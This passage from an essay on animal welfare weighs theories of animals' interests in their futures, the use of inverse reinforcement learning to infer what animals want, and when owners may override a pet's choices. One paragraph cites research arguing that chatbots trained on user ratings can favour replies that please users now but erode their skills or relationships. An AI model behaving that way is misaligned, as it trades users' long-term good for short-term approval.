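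Bradley grants for the sake of argument that cows can't think about their lives as a whole, but he doubts that they live purely in the moment. A cow that sees grass on a hill and walks over to eat it seems to want something it doesn't yet have. The hens that waited six seconds for a jackpot also took account of a short sequence. Velleman could answer that neither animal has to think of itself as the one that will enjoy the food. If he instead allowed welfare to accumulate as far ahead as an animal can look, a jay might be able to have a good night while a hen could have only a good half-minute. It would be strange for a bird's welfare to depend on how far ahead it can look.

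Comparing torture with happiness is easy, because every moment of one future is worse than every moment of the other. The case of the licking dog is harder, because licking makes some moments better and others worse, so we need some way to weigh them. Bradley's example shows that we may reject absurd weightings, but it doesn't tell us which weighting to use. Any reasonable weighting will give less weight to a few minutes of relief than to a week of severe pain, but reasonable weightings may differ when the wound is only a graze.

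Someone could also defend Velleman's conclusion by denying that the dog that licks and the dog that hurts next week are the same individual in the sense that matters. Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, considers a view on which an animal is a series of brief "stages", and only the stages matter morally. She tests this view with the case of a young cat that will die within days, without much discomfort, unless it has surgery. The surgery would cause several days of real pain and a month of discomfort, followed by a long, happy life. Most of us think the vet may operate. But if only stages matter, the vet would be hurting one being so that others could enjoy life, and we don't normally allow that.

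Treating the stages of an animal's life as separate individuals would make most care for animals senseless. A vaccination, for example, would injure one stage to benefit another. Yet this view would make it easier to justify stopping a dog from licking itself, because the stage that licked would be injuring a different individual.

### McMahan and the weakly connected horse

Jeff McMahan takes a more moderate position in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* (2015). He accepts that an animal lasts through time but argues that its present stake in its future, which he calls a time-relative interest, may be small. The size of that stake depends on how much good or bad the future holds and on how closely the animal's mind now is connected to its mind then, through memories, desires, intentions and the like. Since most animals live largely in the present, he thinks they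 have a much weaker interest than people do in what will happen to them years from now.

A time-relative interest resembles discounting, but a discounting formula describes how much an animal does care about a later reward. The interest is meant to capture how much it makes sense to care now, for the animal's own sake, about what will happen to it later. The two can differ, since an anxious person may worry all day about a trivial event next year, and a dog may be oblivious to a future event that will matter to it a great deal.

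Harman thinks McMahan's view leads to the wrong choice for Tommy, a seriously ill horse. Without treatment, Tommy will be comfortable for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery tomorrow, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then have 15 healthy years. If Tommy is only weakly connected to himself five years from now, his present interest in avoiding that later agony may be weaker than his interest in avoiding two bad weeks now. McMahan's view then seems to imply that Tommy should be left untreated.

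McMahan replies that future interests count too. The horse, Tommy, will be alive in five years whether or not he has the surgery. He will then have a strong interest in not being in agony, and this interest is a reason for treating him now. Someone with no reason to care more about Tommy as he is today than as he will be in five years should therefore choose the surgery.

The same is true of the licking dog over a shorter period. Suppose licking brings 10 units of relief now and 100 units of pain next week. If the dog's connection to itself next week is only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its present interest in avoiding the pain is 100 × 0.05, or 5, less than its interest in the relief. But next week its interest in avoiding the pain will be 100. An owner who considers the dog's interests at both times will put the collar on, however weakly the dog is connected to its future.

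McMahan has also discussed a separate reason for giving animals' suffering less weight. In *Animals*, McMahan (2003) held that suffering of a given intensity and duration is equally bad, or almost equally bad, wherever it occurs. *Suffering and Moral Status* explores whether most animals have a moral status that makes their suffering matter less than a person's. The answer doesn't affect the choice about the collar, because if the dog's suffering counts for half as much as ours, that applies to both the discomfort of the collar and the pain of the wound.

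### Caring now and hurting later

Duncan asked whether an animal can take its future into account when it chooses. Evidence about that doesn't settle whether the animal's future pain will matter. A toddler who refuses to have a splinter taken out may be unable to think about next week, but the infection will still hurt then. Harman gives the example of a woman so depressed that she has no desires about the future, although she would soon recover if she lived. Her lack of interest doesn't make that future worthless to her.

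A hen that enters a trap-nest to lay may not be thinking about the afternoon, when she may be hungry and frustrated. Her poor foresight makes her choice weaker evidence, but it does not reduce the harm.

An animal that lives only in the present may suffer more from a stressful event. Abeyesinghe and colleagues point out that such an animal couldn't predict when the event would end, which might make it "all encompassing". Unlike a person in a plaster cast, a dog wearing a collar after an operation can't know that the collar will come off in ten days. On the other hand, an animal that can anticipate events may become anxious beforehand or be disappointed when something it expects doesn't happen, so the dog is probably spared a week of dreading its operation. Both effects matter to the owner's decision, and the first is a reason to look for a milder device than a collar.

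The positions lead to these verdicts on two dogs. The first is likely to reopen a surgical wound by licking it. The second is overfed and will have sore joints and die two years early, as many of the free-feeding Labradors did compared with their littermates.

| What counts | Licking open a surgical wound | Sore joints from overeating | Two years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the dog cares about now | Not bad until it hurts | Not bad until they hurt | Probably not bad |
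| Moments that can't be added (Velleman) | Painful later, but no verdict overall | Painful later, but no verdict overall | Not bad for the dog |
| Present and future interests (McMahan) | Bad for the dog | Bad if the pain outweighs the pleasure of eating | Bad, but less so than for a person |
| Good and bad moments added together (Bradley) | Bad for the dog | Bad if the pain outweighs the pleasure of eating | Bad if the years would have been good |

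The case for the collar is therefore fairly secure. Only the first two positions would withhold the collar, and both have serious problems. Under the first, a pain is unimportant if the animal didn't foresee it, and the second gives no basis for judging a happy life better for a cow than a life of torture.

Sore joints and an early death are both reasons not to let a dog overeat, but they raise different questions. If the dog is in pain at ten, it will have an interest in not being in pain, and its owner can act on that future interest while the dog is young. But if the dog dies at 11 instead of 13, it won't exist at 12 to miss anything. On McMahan's view, much depends on how strong the dog's interest in those two years is while it is still alive, and a dog's weak connection to its future reduces that interest. He would still count the loss, but would give it less weight than someone who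 simply adds up the good days.

An owner who accepts McMahan's view should therefore care more about how a diet will affect the dog's comfort than about how many years it will add. If a dog takes great pleasure in food and is unlikely ever to have painful joints, a strict diet that makes it hungry every day in return for a few more months of life would be hard to justify for the dog's own sake. For a typical young Labrador, the same diet would probably extend its life and delay arthritis, so the owner wouldn't have to decide how much the extra months are worth.

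## Can long-term interests be inferred from behaviour?

An owner who puts a young Labrador on a diet so that it will be comfortable at age ten is acting on an interest the dog has never shown. Artificial intelligence researchers have methods for inferring goals from behaviour, and Ziesche suggests using them on animals. If these methods could infer a dog's long-term interests from a long enough record of its behaviour, the owner would no longer have to guess.

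### Working backwards from what an animal does

In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a number, called a reward, to each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with a record of actions and look for the rewards that would explain them.

Researchers first record what the animal did and what else it could have done. They then assume a rule for how the animal chooses actions based on rewards. Finally, they search for the rewards that would make the recorded actions likely if the animal followed that rule.

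A common assumption is that the animal usually picks the best action but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake. For a dog that can either lick its stitches or rest, this gives

*P*(lick) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βD*))

Here *D* is how much more reward the dog can expect from licking than from resting, with later rewards discounted, and *β* measures how reliably the dog picks the better option. The dog chooses at random when *β* is 0 and almost always picks the better option when *β* is very large.

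Suppose a dog licks its stitches on 88 of the 100 occasions when it has the chance. If *β*, the reliability of its choices, is 1, then *D*, the strength of its preference for licking, must be about 2. If *β* is 2, a *D* of 1 would produce the same record, so researchers can't distinguish a strong preference in an unreliable chooser from a weaker preference in a reliable one. This ambiguity does little harm, because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. The bigger problem is that *D* can be 2 for very different reasons.

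### Four dogs with the same record

The dog may enjoy licking so much that it accepts the pain that follows. It may lick to relieve an itch without considering the future. It may expect licking to heal the wound, perhaps because earlier scrapes felt better soon after it licked them. Or it may lick compulsively, without getting any pleasure or relief.

The table gives each explanation some invented numbers. In every case, licking reopens the wound and causes 20 units of pain the following week.

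| Why the dog licks | Where the difference of 2 comes from | Overall effect of licking on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| It enjoys licking and accepts the cost | 22 of pleasure minus 20 of later pain | Gains 2 |
| It wants relief and ignores the future | 2 of relief, with later pain counted as 0 | Loses 18 |
| It wrongly expects licking to heal the wound | 2 of expected benefit, which never comes | Loses 20 |
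| It licks compulsively | An urge as strong as a reward of 2, with no benefit | Loses 20 |

In the last column, later pain has the same weight as present pleasure. All four dogs lick 88% of the time, so a month of video would show the same behaviour from each, even though licking is good for one of them and bad for the other three.

Suppose researchers use a program built on the assumptions that the dog has true beliefs, takes full account of the future and acts only for reward. They can then conclude only that the dog enjoys licking enough to accept the harm it causes. More footage would only strengthen this conclusion, because the mistake is in the assumptions.

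### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an agent's preferences can't be inferred from its behaviour alone, even by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. They divide an agent into a reward, which represents its preferences, and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. A planner could be so rigid that it produced the same behaviour whatever the reward was, so any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because a planner can be just as rigid in those.

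That part of the argument is almost trivial, as they say themselves. The surprising part is about simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the reward and the planner. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a dog's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The dog wants nothing, and its planner is just a list of what it does in each situation.
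- The dog wants, at each moment, exactly what it does at that moment, and never looks ahead.
- The dog hates exactly what it does, and always picks what it hates most.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must include in some form. A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it must also specify how the animal goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with evidence that human biases are numerous and that people disagree about what is rational, but they don't prove it.

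They also show that reversing both the goals and the planner in any explanation produces another of about the same complexity. The explanation that a dog seeks comfort and usually finds it is therefore hardly simpler than the explanation that it seeks pain and is very bad at finding it. These results assume that complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that expressed the sensible explanation in a single character. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but it would be odd for conclusions about a dog's welfare to depend on which language we chose.

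Nobody believes that a dog wants pain but is very bad at finding it. We reject that explanation because we assume that pain is bad for dogs and that animals usually get something out of what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. People share enough of them to agree fairly often about what other people want, and most of us would agree that pain is bad for dogs. But that agreement rules out only the absurd explanations, and all four accounts of the licking dog are compatible with it.

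We could try to get the missing assumption from evolution. Licking wounds probably helped wolves, so we might treat the dog as a sensible animal in the wrong surroundings and ask what goal the licking used to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea for people, but think it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also object that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as what natural selection favours, and this objection applies to dogs too.

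### Allowing for known mistakes

If researchers have to assume a model of how an animal makes decisions, they can at least choose one that includes realistic mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents with false beliefs and agents with hyperbolic discounting, which can make an agent abandon its own plans.

In one simulation, people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. Hyperbolic discounting explains her choice, because she prefers the café from a distance but finds the doughnut more tempting once she is a few steps away. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route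 to the café that avoids the shop.

To infer what someone wants, the program considers many possible agents that differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount and how often they make mistakes. It calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed route, and combines this with how plausible that agent was to begin with. In one test, the same agent ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on a third, taking Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without this kind of discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts, because the agent chose them more often.

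The researchers also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café, which is close to an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points. The result shows that people don't simply count choices, but not that they are right about what the agent wants. Agreement with human judgement may be a reasonable test for questions about lunch, since most people have given in to tempting food themselves. It would be a weaker test for dogs, since people have no experience of being a dog with stitches.

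A false belief could also explain Beth's choice. If her longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have gone that way for noodles, thinking it was open. Evans and colleagues' program assigns a probability to each such explanation. A similar program could assign probabilities to the four accounts of the licking dog, but because the record fits all four equally well, it would not change the probabilities the researchers started with.

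We would learn more if the dog did something that only some of the accounts predict. The pigeons that removed a temptation in advance behaved rather like Beth. If a dog regularly avoided the quiet corner where it tends to lick, we would have some reason to think it preferred not to lick, even if it licked whenever it ended up there.

### When even the right assumptions are not enough

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a gym example to show how an agent's plans can change. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. The agent gives half weight to anything one step away and a third to anything two steps away. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile.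 Once the agent has joined, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

An agent whose preferences change over time might stick to its original plan, start and then give up without having expected to, or foresee that it would give up and never start. So researchers have to assume both how steeply an agent discounts future rewards and how it responds to its changing preferences.

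Skalse and Abate prove that an agent's behaviour may not reveal enough about its rewards to show what would be best under a different kind of discounting, even if researchers get both assumptions right and can observe the agent for ever. The result holds for nearly every environment they consider, provided the two kinds of discounting treat the first step differently. This matters for animals because someone who wants to protect a dog's long-term interests will usually give its future more weight than the dog does.

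Suppose a dog gives tomorrow half as much weight as today. Licking its wound brings 7 units of relief now, while leaving it alone brings 10 units of comfort tomorrow. The dog values that comfort at only 5 today, so it will usually lick. A second dog also gets 7 units from licking, but leaving the wound alone brings it 5 units today, perhaps because it dislikes the taste of the ointment, and nothing tomorrow. It will behave in exactly the same way. If we count tomorrow as fully as today, the first dog should leave its wound alone (10 against 7) and the second should lick (7 against 5). Even with a perfect record of the licking, an owner couldn't tell which of these dogs they had.

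The owner could find out by changing the circumstances, in this case by washing off the ointment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations of how much choosing what to observe helps. A program could watch an agent in any of 100 mazes, all with the same three goals. When the program picked the mazes itself, it learned as much from 20 runs as from 100 with the mazes taken in turn. The program often picked mazes with no solution. In an open maze with every goal blocked, the agent moved at random, which showed that it placed equal value on all the places it could reach.

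A study of real dogs could also look for the most informative change instead of just collecting more footage. But the researchers already knew how the simulated agent made decisions, and we don't know how a dog does.

Animals also learn, so their early behaviour may reflect inexperience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches an agent start badly and improve. It proves that some methods can recover the agent's preferences under certain conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. An overfed dog probably never learns in this way, but a dog that goes through several operations might if it came to connect licking with pain.

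### Goals inferred from worms and mice

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to real animals. In 2018, Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues used it on *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, as it moved across a surface that was warmer at one end. Worms that had eaten at a certain temperature moved towards it, while worms that had gone hungry at that temperature moved away. The rewards that best explained the fed worms' movements depended on both the temperature and how fast it was changing, while those for the hungry worms depended only on the temperature. These rewards summarise how the worms steer, and a researcher can use them without believing that worms enjoy warmth.

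Mice switch between goals, which a single fixed reward can't describe. In one widely used data set, ten water-deprived mice explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. One dead end supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to go elsewhere. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) analyses these movements with a method that estimates a mouse's current goal from its recent history. The paper reports three goals, which it labels water, home and exploration.

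The method predicted the mice's movements better than SWIRL, a similar method from 2025. It scored −0.65 on movements not used to train it, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these scores are averages per move, as their size suggests, the new method typically gave the mouse's actual next move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL. Guessing at random among the four possible moves would give 25%.

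However, Sheng and colleagues chose the number of goals themselves. They used three, partly because predictions improved little with more, and partly because SWIRL's main results also used three. They also decided in advance how steeply the mice discounted future rewards, using a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 5% of its full value. The results therefore can't show how far ahead the mice were looking, which is what we would most like to know about a licking dog.

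The inferred rewards help to predict where a thirsty mouse in this labyrinth will go next, but they don't measure how good it is for the mouse to get there. Water is good for a thirsty mouse, but we know that from physiology. If the dead end had supplied something the mouse wanted just as much but that slowly damaged its kidneys, the inferred rewards could have been the same.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards from mice's spontaneous behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, and found a correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine measured in their brains, so each measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make the inferred reward a measure of pleasure, because Berridge's experiments suggest that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking.

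Mice may also decide differently from the way these methods assume. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with programs trained by reinforcement learning in an arena where both had to avoid an artificial predator that delivered blasts of air. The mice hesitated near the entrance and kept away from the predator after a single blast. The programs went straight across and usually needed several blasts before they changed their behaviour. Researchers who assumed that mice decide as the programs do might conclude that the mice found the entrance rewarding, when they were probably being careful.

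Chatbot developers have a similar problem with people. They often train their systems on users' ratings, which reflect what pleased someone at the time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that such training can favour replies that satisfy users now but weaken their skills or relationships over time. Users can complain later about these effects, but a dog with sore hips can't tell anyone that it regrets overeating.

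### Choices that depend on the other options

Standard methods of inference also assume that each option has a value of its own, whatever else is available. Bateson gives reasons to doubt this. Suppose an animal is choosing between bedding A, which scores 40 for comfort and 20 for cleanliness, and bedding B, which scores 20 for comfort and 40 for cleanliness. An animal that adds up the scores will value the two beddings equally. So will an animal that only ranks the beddings on each quality, since each comes first on one and second on the other.

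If the animals are also offered bedding C, which scores 30 for comfort and 10 for cleanliness, the animal that adds up scores still values A and B equally. But for the animal that uses ranks, B falls to third for comfort, while A stays first for comfort and second for cleanliness. This animal now prefers A to B, although neither bedding has changed. Ranking may have evolved because it takes less effort than adding and usually gives much the same answer.

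Bateson lists seven comparisons, in honeybees, starlings, grey jays and rufous hummingbirds, in which a third option changed the animals' relative preference between the original two. In three of them, one of the original options took a larger share of all choices than before. The preference between the original options reversed in two comparisons, both with hummingbirds.

The seven comparisons all involve food, and they don't show how common such effects are. Some may also have a more ordinary explanation. If an animal sometimes goes to the left whatever is there, some of these choices will go to a third option when one is added, which will make the animal's favourite look more popular. Still, a value that researchers infer from one set of options may not hold for another.

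A simpler problem is that an animal may value one thing less when it has a substitute. Captive mink valued a water pool much more than toys when they had both, but they might have valued the toys more without the pool. A farmer whose mink have no pool could therefore wrongly conclude from this result that toys matter little to them. Similarly, a dog's enthusiasm for licking when it is shut indoors with nothing else to do may be a poor guide to how much it would want to lick if it had a chew or company.

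Some things that matter to an animal may never appear among its options. Franks observed that it is easier to ask a zebrafish about bloodworms than about health, and warns that animals may then seem to care more about whatever is easier to ask about. Inverse reinforcement learning could make this worse. A record of a dog's life contains thousands of choices about food but none in which the dog knowingly chooses between healthy and arthritic hips. A program would therefore be unjustified in inferring from that record that the dog doesn't care about healthy hips.

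### Evidence that separates the accounts

The four accounts of the licking dog all fit what it does now, but they predict different behaviour if something changes. The table gives the simplest predictions.

| Why the dog licks | If a vet relieves the itch | If one room was where it could lick | If it learns that licking leads to pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It enjoys licking and accepts the cost | Licks as before | Prefers that room | Licks as before |
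| It wants relief and ignores the future | Licks less | Prefers that room while the wound itches | Licks as before |
| It wrongly expects licking to heal the wound | Licks as before | No strong preference | Licks less |
| It licks compulsively | Licks as before | No strong preference | Licks as before |

The easiest test is to treat the itch with a drug, which may help the dog whatever the result. If the licking stops, the dog was probably seeking relief, unless the drug just made it sleepy. If the licking continues, the drug may not have relieved the itch, or the dog may have been licking for another reason.

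Researchers can also let an animal treat itself. In 2000, Danbury and colleagues offered lame and sound broiler chickens two feeds of different colours, one containing the painkiller carprofen. After the birds learned to tell the feeds apart, the lame ones ate more of the drugged feed than the sound ones did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed it chose. The drug also improved the lame birds' walking.

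A liking for the taste or colour of the drugged feed can't easily explain why lamer birds ate more of it. The experiment is good evidence that lameness hurts, though the birds may also have valued moving more easily. They could learn which feed helped because the drug worked fairly quickly, as vitamin C did for the heat-stressed chicks. But the experiment doesn't show that chickens can look after their long-term interests. Prolonged use of drugs like carprofen can damage the stomach and kidneys, and a bird that felt better after eating would have had no warning of this.

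A conditioned place preference test can show how an experience felt to an animal without making the animal work for it. Franks explains that researchers first measure how much time the animal spends in a neutral place, then give it an experience there, and later see whether it spends more time there when the experience is no longer available. In 2009, Tamara King and colleagues used this method with painkillers injected into the spine. Rats with nerve injuries came to prefer the chamber where they had received the drug, while uninjured rats did not. The injured rats were therefore probably in pain even when nobody was touching them, and the drug attracted them because it relieved that pain.

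A similar test could show whether a dog finds licking pleasant or soothing. The dog could spend time in two rooms, wearing a body suit that exposes a harmless itchy patch in only one of them. If it licked whenever it could but later showed no preference for the room where licking was possible, compulsion would become a more likely explanation. If it did prefer that room, licking had probably been pleasant or soothing. But the test would reflect only how the dog felt in the room. If licking caused pain a few days later, the dog would feel it somewhere else, so the pain wouldn't affect its preference.

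Offering an animal the same choice again after it has experienced both options can reveal a mistaken expectation. If it changes its choice, it probably made the earlier one without knowing what would follow. If it doesn't, it may accept the harm or may never have connected the harm with the choice. Researchers can run this test with hens choosing between floors, but it would be wrong to let a dog reopen its stitches repeatedly to see whether it learns. An owner could still compare a dog's behaviour after its second operation with its behaviour after the first, although the two wounds may not itch equally.

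None of these tests measures the later harm. To measure it, vets have to follow wounds over several weeks and record how often each dog licked, whether the wound reopened and how long it took to heal. These records could show whether 20 units was a realistic figure for the pain in the first table or should have been nearer 1. Vets would still need the behavioural tests to estimate how much relief licking brings.

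### Giving AI systems the raw data

In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche's main proposal for finding out what animals value is to have AI systems look for patterns in all kinds of data about them. The data would include health measurements, camera footage and readings from microchips under the skin, and he suggests inverse reinforcement learning as one way to analyse them. He insists on raw data because people have a stake in animals' meat, milk and habitats, which may bias their conclusions. He also expects the AI systems to be cleverer than people and to notice things people miss.

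His worry about bias is reasonable. A summary of a farm's records might report how fast its pigs grew but leave out how often they tried to escape. Even researchers with no commercial interest can distort data by tidying them up. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) cautions that using a curated version of some animal movement data could introduce bias and distort the animals' natural pattern of behaviour.

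Raw data could be especially useful for finding delayed harm. An AI system with feeding and veterinary records from a million dogs might detect the link between large dinners and sore hips, which no single dog can detect, and might identify the dogs most at risk. It would still have to separate the effect of food from other differences between households, which is hard without an experiment like the one on 48 Labradors.

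However, someone always has to decide what to record. A microchip can log a dog's movements and temperature but not its itch. The conditions in which animals are observed also limit what the data can show. Franks imagines researchers who drop a plastic cube into a tank and see that the crabs avoid it. They could conclude that crabs dislike novelty, or only that crabs living in small, barren tanks dislike unnatural objects. A million hours of footage from the same tanks wouldn't show which conclusion was right, however sophisticated the analysis.

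More intelligence doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the methods they criticise would fail however powerful they became, unless someone built in assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour. Ziesche himself quotes Seth Baum's warning that designers "must make sweeping assumptions" to infer a cow's or a frog's ethics from any measurement. He recommends animal welfare science as a remedy. The field can provide good measurements, but its leading figures disagree about whether health, feelings or choices matter most. If a system learned from their data without being told which to favour, its designers would still have decided that, perhaps without noticing, when they chose what it should predict or maximise.

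A better version of the proposal would keep the raw data but state the assumptions. The system could estimate what will happen to a wound if the dog licks it, then work out whether licking is good for the dog under each plausible account of why it licks. In the first table, where a reopened surgical wound counts as a loss of 20 units, licking is bad for the dog on three of the four accounts. The exception is the account on which the dog enjoys licking more than it minds the pain of an open wound, which few vets would believe.

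If the graze does only 1 unit of harm, the same calculation gives a different result. Licking is then good for a dog that enjoys it or finds relief in it, and bad for a dog that licks compulsively or wrongly expects it to help. Treating the itch and watching what the dog does next might show which of these applies, but more footage of the dog licking wouldn't.

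## When an animal's choice should be overridden

An owner can't always wait to find out why a dog is licking a wound. If the wound is fresh, the owner must decide that night whether to put a collar on the dog. A collar is an override because it stops the dog from doing what it chooses, for the sake of its own welfare. Closing a gate beside a busy road and keeping chocolate out of the dog's reach are also overrides.

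### Guardians of animals and of children

The usual defence of overriding an animal's choice compares animals with young children. A parent holds a toddler's hand near traffic and has the child vaccinated even if the child screams. John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with adults for their own good but accepted it for children. The same reasons seem to apply to a dog, since it doesn't understand dangers that its owner does, and it depends on its owner for almost everything.

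But children grow up, and in 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' interference as a kind of bet that the child will later see the point of it. A grown woman can be glad that her parents had her vaccinated, or tell them that they were wrong to keep her away from other children. A dog can't later endorse or criticise its owner's decisions, so the owner lacks both a justification that parents have and a source of correction.

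The lack of later approval matters less than it first seems. Parents should protect their children from infection, even those who will die before they grow up or will never be able to understand what a vaccine is. So the main justification for vaccinating a child must be the good it does the child, and later approval is evidence that the parents judged this correctly. An owner can also appeal to the dog's good, but has to look for evidence elsewhere, in how the wound heals and how the dog behaves with the collar on and off.

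In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, the philosophers Healey and Pepper (2025) point out that parents are also supposed to make a child increasingly independent. We would object to parents who tried to keep a child obedient and dependent for life, but pets stay under human control until they die. Healey and Pepper conclude that people should stop keeping pets. They argue that only an individual's own interests can justify power over that individual, and that even those interests can't justify it if whoever holds the power is to blame for the problem it solves.

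In one example, Anna pushes a child into a pond because she enjoys giving orders and knows that only she can direct the rescue. The bystanders should obey her to save the child, but this doesn't make her power over them legitimate. Similarly, a dog needs an owner to run its life only because people keep breeding dogs to live as pets.

*Don't Void Your Pets*, a reply to this case against keeping pets, argues that guardianship is justified if an animal's life is clearly good overall and is the best life realistically available to it. The two sides disagree about whether giving an animal a good life answers the objection to how a person came to have power over it. This disagreement doesn't affect tonight's decision about the collar, because Healey and Pepper accept that people often have a duty to control the pets that already depend on them.

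Even someone who rejects that conclusion can accept that power over an animal needs a justification based on the animal's interests. An owner who uses a collar to stop her dog licking because the sound keeps her awake may have a good reason, but she isn't acting as the dog's guardian.

### Letting the animal decide

The political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think we owe animals much more control over their lives. *Interspecies Justice*, an earlier paper by Pepper and Healey, quotes their claim that many animals want to decide where and how they live, whom they live and mate with, what activities they take up, and when they eat or sleep.

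On Pepper and Healey's account, if an animal has a right to decide something, its choice settles the matter, and people may not weigh that choice against the animal's welfare. In the same way, a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses. An animal has this right if it has a strong enough interest in controlling that part of its life and is competent to make the decision. A dog may be competent to choose between the couch and a walk but not to choose a medical treatment.

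On one account, animals can't consent, because consenting means deliberately waiving a right, and animals probably have no concept of rights. But an animal can assent by showing in its behaviour that it accepts something, and dissent by struggling, hiding or refusing. Its assent counts only if it understands what it is accepting and has a real opportunity to refuse. A dog that puts up with being brushed may have assented, but people need clearer evidence before they use an animal for riding or work.

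A man called Dan feeds Hubert, a stray cat, during the Canadian winter and often invites him indoors. Hubert usually accepts, but sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. On this view, Dan must leave him there, even though a car might hit him or he might get frostbite, because Hubert knows what being outside is like and could come in if he wanted.

If a deadly virus is spreading among the local cats, however, Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated. Hubert can't understand what a vaccine is for, so his resistance doesn't settle whether he should be vaccinated. It is still a reason against it, because the struggle will distress him and because getting what he wants may be good for him in itself.

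In their last case, a cat called Sorensen is terrified of the vet and needs surgery for a minor complaint. Without the surgery, he may be slightly uncomfortable or less mobile but would otherwise be healthy. Sorensen isn't competent to decide, but it may still be best for his owner to cancel the operation, because his terror could outweigh the benefit.

The snow and virus cases are less distinct than they seem. Hubert knows that snow is cold, but he may have no more idea of frostbite than of a virus. Animals will be competent to decide very little if competence requires understanding the worst that could happen. But if it requires only familiarity with the situation, a dog might be competent to decide to lick a wound, since it knows how licking feels. The account is most convincing where the animal knows nearly everything that matters from its own experience, as when it chooses whether to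 play or let someone stroke it.

If the licking dog can't connect licking with infection, its case is like the unvaccinated cat's, and its owner may weigh its wishes against its welfare, much as a guardian would. A guardian and someone who accepts the dog's right to decide would differ mainly over ordinary choices. The guardian might drag a healthy dog out for a walk because exercise is good for it, while the other would let it stay on the couch. But if the dog refuses every day, the problem is the same as with daily overeating, because the dog never chooses the pattern as a whole.

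### Is choosing good in itself?

Animals may enjoy making choices, apart from what they get by choosing. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) reviews the evidence. In one study, Perdue and colleagues gave capuchin monkeys a set of computer tasks. Before starting, a monkey could pick an icon that let it choose the order of the tasks, or another that made it follow an order set by the computer. The monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer's order was the same as one they had chosen before.

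This suggests that the monkeys valued choosing, and not just a particular order or a bigger reward. Another possible explanation is that a monkey's favourite order may change from day to day, so a copy of an earlier order wouldn't always match what it wanted now. But in a later experiment, capuchins seemed to want to keep an option open. They sometimes picked an icon they liked less just to stop it disappearing from the screen, although both icons brought the same overall rate of reward.

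Other studies looked at whether control reduces stress. Monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about as much cortisol in their blood as monkeys that never heard the noise, while monkeys with no control had more. In another study, giving polar bears access to private dens reduced repetitive behaviour and increased social play, although the bears spent only 2% more of their time in the dens when these were open. Englund and Cronin suggest that having the choice helped the bears more than the dens themselves did. But a bear that rarely uses a den may still be calmer because it knows it can retreat there. If so, the bears benefited from having somewhere to hide, and a choice between two identical objects would have helped them less.

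Most of this research is on primates, and few studies directly measure how having a choice affects welfare. Nobody knows how many options are best, or whether too many would overwhelm an animal, as can happen with people. It is also unclear what happens when a keeper gives an animal a choice and later takes it away, as in every temporary override.

None of the capuchins chose something that would injure it. The experiments give us a reason to offer animals more choices, and they suggest that an animal that is stopped may lose more than the thing it wanted. They can't show that this extra loss is worse than a reopened wound. An owner can often reduce the loss by letting the animal choose among safe options. A dog that has to wear a collar can still choose where to sleep, which toy to have and whether to be stroked.

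### Sows and chickens that cannot safely eat their fill

Farmers restrict the food of breeding sows and broiler breeders (the parents of chickens raised for meat) for much of their lives, whereas a dog wears a protective collar for days. Pregnant sows that get too fat may become ill or have trouble walking. Rationing keeps them healthy and productive but leaves them hungry.

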